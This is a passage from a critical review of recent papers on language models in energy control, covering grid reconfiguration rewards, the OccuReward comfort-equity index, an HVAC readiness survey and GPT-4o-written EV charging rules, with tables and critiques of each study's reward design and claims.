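A language model can also help with training while people keep control of the reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on two grids from RTE's competitions. The reward and the penalty for unsafe operation are formulas written by hand. Every 200 training steps, the system picks past actions that earned a low reward and describes the situation to a small language model, which suggests a different way to connect the lines. The simulator tries the suggestion, and the learner trains on the result alongside the original experience.

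On the larger grid, with 118 substations, the trained policies prevented a blackout for 357 five-minute steps on average, or about 30 hours. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning lasted 92 steps, and those from the best alternative, which also used a language model, lasted 271. On a grid with 36 substations, a method that corrected actions with a simple physical rule caused fewer overloads (0.45% compared with 0.82%), but its policies lasted half as long. The language model increased training time from five hours to 35, though the finished policy runs without it.

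The reward matters as much here as in any other method because it determines which actions the language model reconsiders. But the published formula can't be the one the researchers used, because it can't produce a positive number from ordinary readings, and all the returns in the results are positive. It also penalises a high ratio of consumption to generation, even though a high ratio means that little power is lost in the lines. One of the rewards in van der Sar and colleagues' survey gives more points for a high ratio.

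The safety penalty has a similar problem. In training, a voltage violation has a weight of 0.9 and an overload 0.1, but the score used to judge the policies reverses these weights. A grid operator could not safely reuse this reward without seeing the code.

### Whose comfort the reward serves

A comfort term usually applies the same preferred temperature to every occupant. In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) asked whether rewards written by a language model leave some occupants less comfortable than others. They used an international database of comfort ratings to describe four groups. Each group's comfortable range is the middle half of the temperatures its members rated as comfortable. Satisfaction is 1 inside this range and falls linearly outside it, reaching 0 when the temperature is outside the range by the group's tolerance. For example, elderly women have a range of 21.3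 to 23.8 °C and a tolerance of 1 °C, so their satisfaction at 24.3 °C is 0.5.

The *Comfort Equity Index* (CEI) measures how unequal the groups' satisfaction is:

$$\text{CEI} = 1 - \frac{\big(\sum_i S_i\big)^2}{n \sum_i S_i^2}$$

Here *S*<sub>i</sub> is the satisfaction of group *i* and *n* is the number of groups. If all groups are equally satisfied, the CEI is 0. If only one of four groups is satisfied at all, it is 0.75.

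Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a reward for a simulated district of five homes in three rounds. In the first round, the researchers gave it only the energy goals. In the second, they added feedback on energy use. In the third, they added the CEI and each group's satisfaction, and let it include a term for equity, which they had ruled out in the first two rounds. They trained five policies per round.

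| Group | Comfortable range (°C) | Tolerance (°C) | Satisfaction, rounds 1 and 2 | Satisfaction, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 23.6–27.7 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Elderly women | 21.3–23.8 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Middle-aged women | 21.9–26.2 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| "Health-sensitive" | 22.1–27.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| **CEI** | | | **0.19** | **0.008** |

In the first two rounds, the satisfaction scores add up to 2.4 and their squares to 1.77, so the CEI is 1 − 5.76/7.07, or 0.19. In the third round, the language model gave equity a weight of 0.15. Every group became more satisfied, and the energy cost score fell from 1.218 to 1.179.

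Zaregarizi and Yavari conclude that revising the reward greatly improved equity and saved energy. The equity claim has a serious problem, because they acknowledge that their policy can't set the temperature in the homes. The homes come from CityLearn, the simulator that Nweye and colleagues used in *MERLIN*, and the policy in that paper controls only the batteries. Zaregarizi and Yavari don't explain how a new reward could have changed room temperatures. They also contradict themselves about what elderly women need, attributing the improvement to warmer rooms in one place and saying in another that the rooms are too warm for these women.

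The saving is also uncertain. The difference of 0.039 is about the same size as the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.037 in the first two rounds and 0.057 in the third). In the third round, the language model also put more weight on using solar power and on the battery's charge. The cost score includes both, so these changes could explain the improvement without any link to equity. An ordinary rule-based controller scored 1.125, better than the policies from any round.

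The experiment can't show whether language models cause unequal comfort, because Zaregarizi and Yavari don't report how satisfied the groups were under the rule-based controller or under a reward written by a person. Also, the data on elderly women come from only 298 ratings, and the paper's table defines the "health-sensitive" group only by age, as everyone from 45 to 60.

The CEI can give a perfect score when everyone is uncomfortable. If every group's satisfaction were 0.12, for example, the CEI would be 0, the best possible value. The language model's input also included each group's satisfaction, which makes this problem less likely to go unnoticed. A rule that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group, like one of the welfare functions for ARMMAN's calls, would avoid the problem.

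### Readiness for real buildings

In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), Neubauer, Hong and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They counted a system as ready now only if it had a record of sustained or repeated use in real buildings, with a limited task and human oversight. They judged that none of the 66 met this standard, three were close to practical use, and 63 were suitable only for research.

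Fifteen of the studies were about control, and 12 of those used only simulations. The two control studies that came close to practical use describe the same trial of about seven and a half weeks in a real office. A language model chose the temperature settings using heat maps and occupants' comments, and energy use fell by 47.9%. This result is encouraging for language models as supervised controllers but provides little evidence about rewards.

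Reward design is not one of the review's five categories, but its main warning about another category also applies to rewards. When language models write computer models of buildings, the code often runs without errors but describes the building wrongly. Neubauer and colleagues criticise studies that assume code is correct because it runs. A reward program can fail in the same way, and the checks in Yang and colleagues' second step would not catch a penalty that is valid but far too small.

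The review also explains why a method that works in a simulator may never be used in a particular building. Manufacturers label sensors differently, old buildings have often been altered several times, and documents are missing. Connecting a new controller therefore often costs more than the energy it would save. For the manager of a small office, this could be a bigger obstacle than specifying the reward. Neubauer and colleagues suggest using language models for this groundwork first, such as tidying up sensor names or helping engineers find information in manuals.

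### Controllers without a trained policy

If a reward is hard to write, it may be better not to train a policy at all. In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging*, Purnananda, Wruck and Guo (2026) had the language model GPT-4o write the rule for charging an electric car at a simulated household with solar panels in New South Wales. Every five minutes, the rule determines whether to charge the car, sell power from its battery or do nothing.

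They compared a human-written rule, which stores spare solar power and sells when the price is high, with four ways of using the language model.

| Use of the language model | Profit | Profit of the human-written rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a rule from a description alone | 6.21 | 8.87 | 70% |
| Writes a rule that imitates the human-written one | 6.79 | 8.87 | 77% |
| Starts from examples, then revises its rule using test results | 3.15 | 2.66 | 118% |
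| Makes the decisions itself while the system runs | 16.84 | 8.87 | 190% |

The third row comes from a separate experiment, as its much lower baseline shows, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Having the language model make decisions directly earned the most, but the calls to it cost 8 to 10 dollars per run. If the profits are also in dollars, these fees would use up the entire gain of about 8. The revised rule cost about 20 cents to produce and nothing to run.

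The advantage of such a rule is that people can read it. Purnananda and colleagues print an example about 15 lines long. It charges the car at full power if electricity costs less than 0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the battery is below 80% and the driver leaves in more than 150 minutes. It sells power if the price is above 0.13, the battery is above 70%, the household is using a fair amount of electricity and the solar panels are producing very little. Otherwise it does nothing.

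A reader can see two problems in this rule that would not be visible in a neural network. The first is serious, and a driver could find it without knowing how to program. If the car comes home with its battery at 30% and has to leave again in two hours, the rule won't charge it at any price. A test covering only a few days in one household could easily miss this. The second problem is that the rule's inputs don't include a price forecast, which contradicts the paper's claim that the language model learned to plan ahead using forecasts.

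Someone still had to decide how bad it is for a driver to be left without enough charge, because the system chose between rules by their profit minus penalties for a nearly empty battery and a dissatisfied driver. But nobody had to add shaping, because there was no learner to guide. Purnananda and colleagues did not compare their rules with a trained policy, so the study can't show how much profit a household gives up by using a rule it can read.

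A language model can also turn a description of a problem into equations for a conventional optimiser. Purnananda and colleagues mention OptiMUS, a system from 2024 that writes such equations and corrects them when the optimiser reports an error. An optimiser can treat a safety limit as a rule that no solution may break, so the user doesn't have to weigh violations against money. The manager of the office could require at least 20 °C during working hours and ask for the cheapest plan that achieves it. That is much easier than putting a price on an hour of cold, although the manager would still need a model of how quickly the rooms cool.

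A written rule works best when a decision depends on a few measurements and someone has to be able to check it, as with a single car or boiler. It is less suitable when many devices affect each other, and it may need rewriting when prices change. An optimiser is better when engineers know the equations and can solve them in time. Yang and colleagues' two networks seem to fit this case if the operator has decent forecasts. Neubauer and colleagues also favour conventional methods over language models for well-defined numerical problems. For control, they find language models most promising when the models make suggestions to a conventional controller and a physical model checks each one.

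Learned policies are easiest to justify for problems with too many options for an optimiser and too many interactions for a short rule, such as rearranging a transmission grid. Even the grid with 36 substations offers more than 60,000 switching actions at every step, and each one affects what the operator can do later. Van der Sar and colleagues report that existing optimisers struggle at this scale.

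Even there, some researchers have avoided writing a reward. Eight of the 22 solutions in the survey learn by imitating an expert, and three of those use no reinforcement learning at all. The expert is a program that tries many actions and picks the one that minimizes the load on the busiest line. These policies therefore learn to favor plan Y over plan X, although nobody wrote that preference into a reward.
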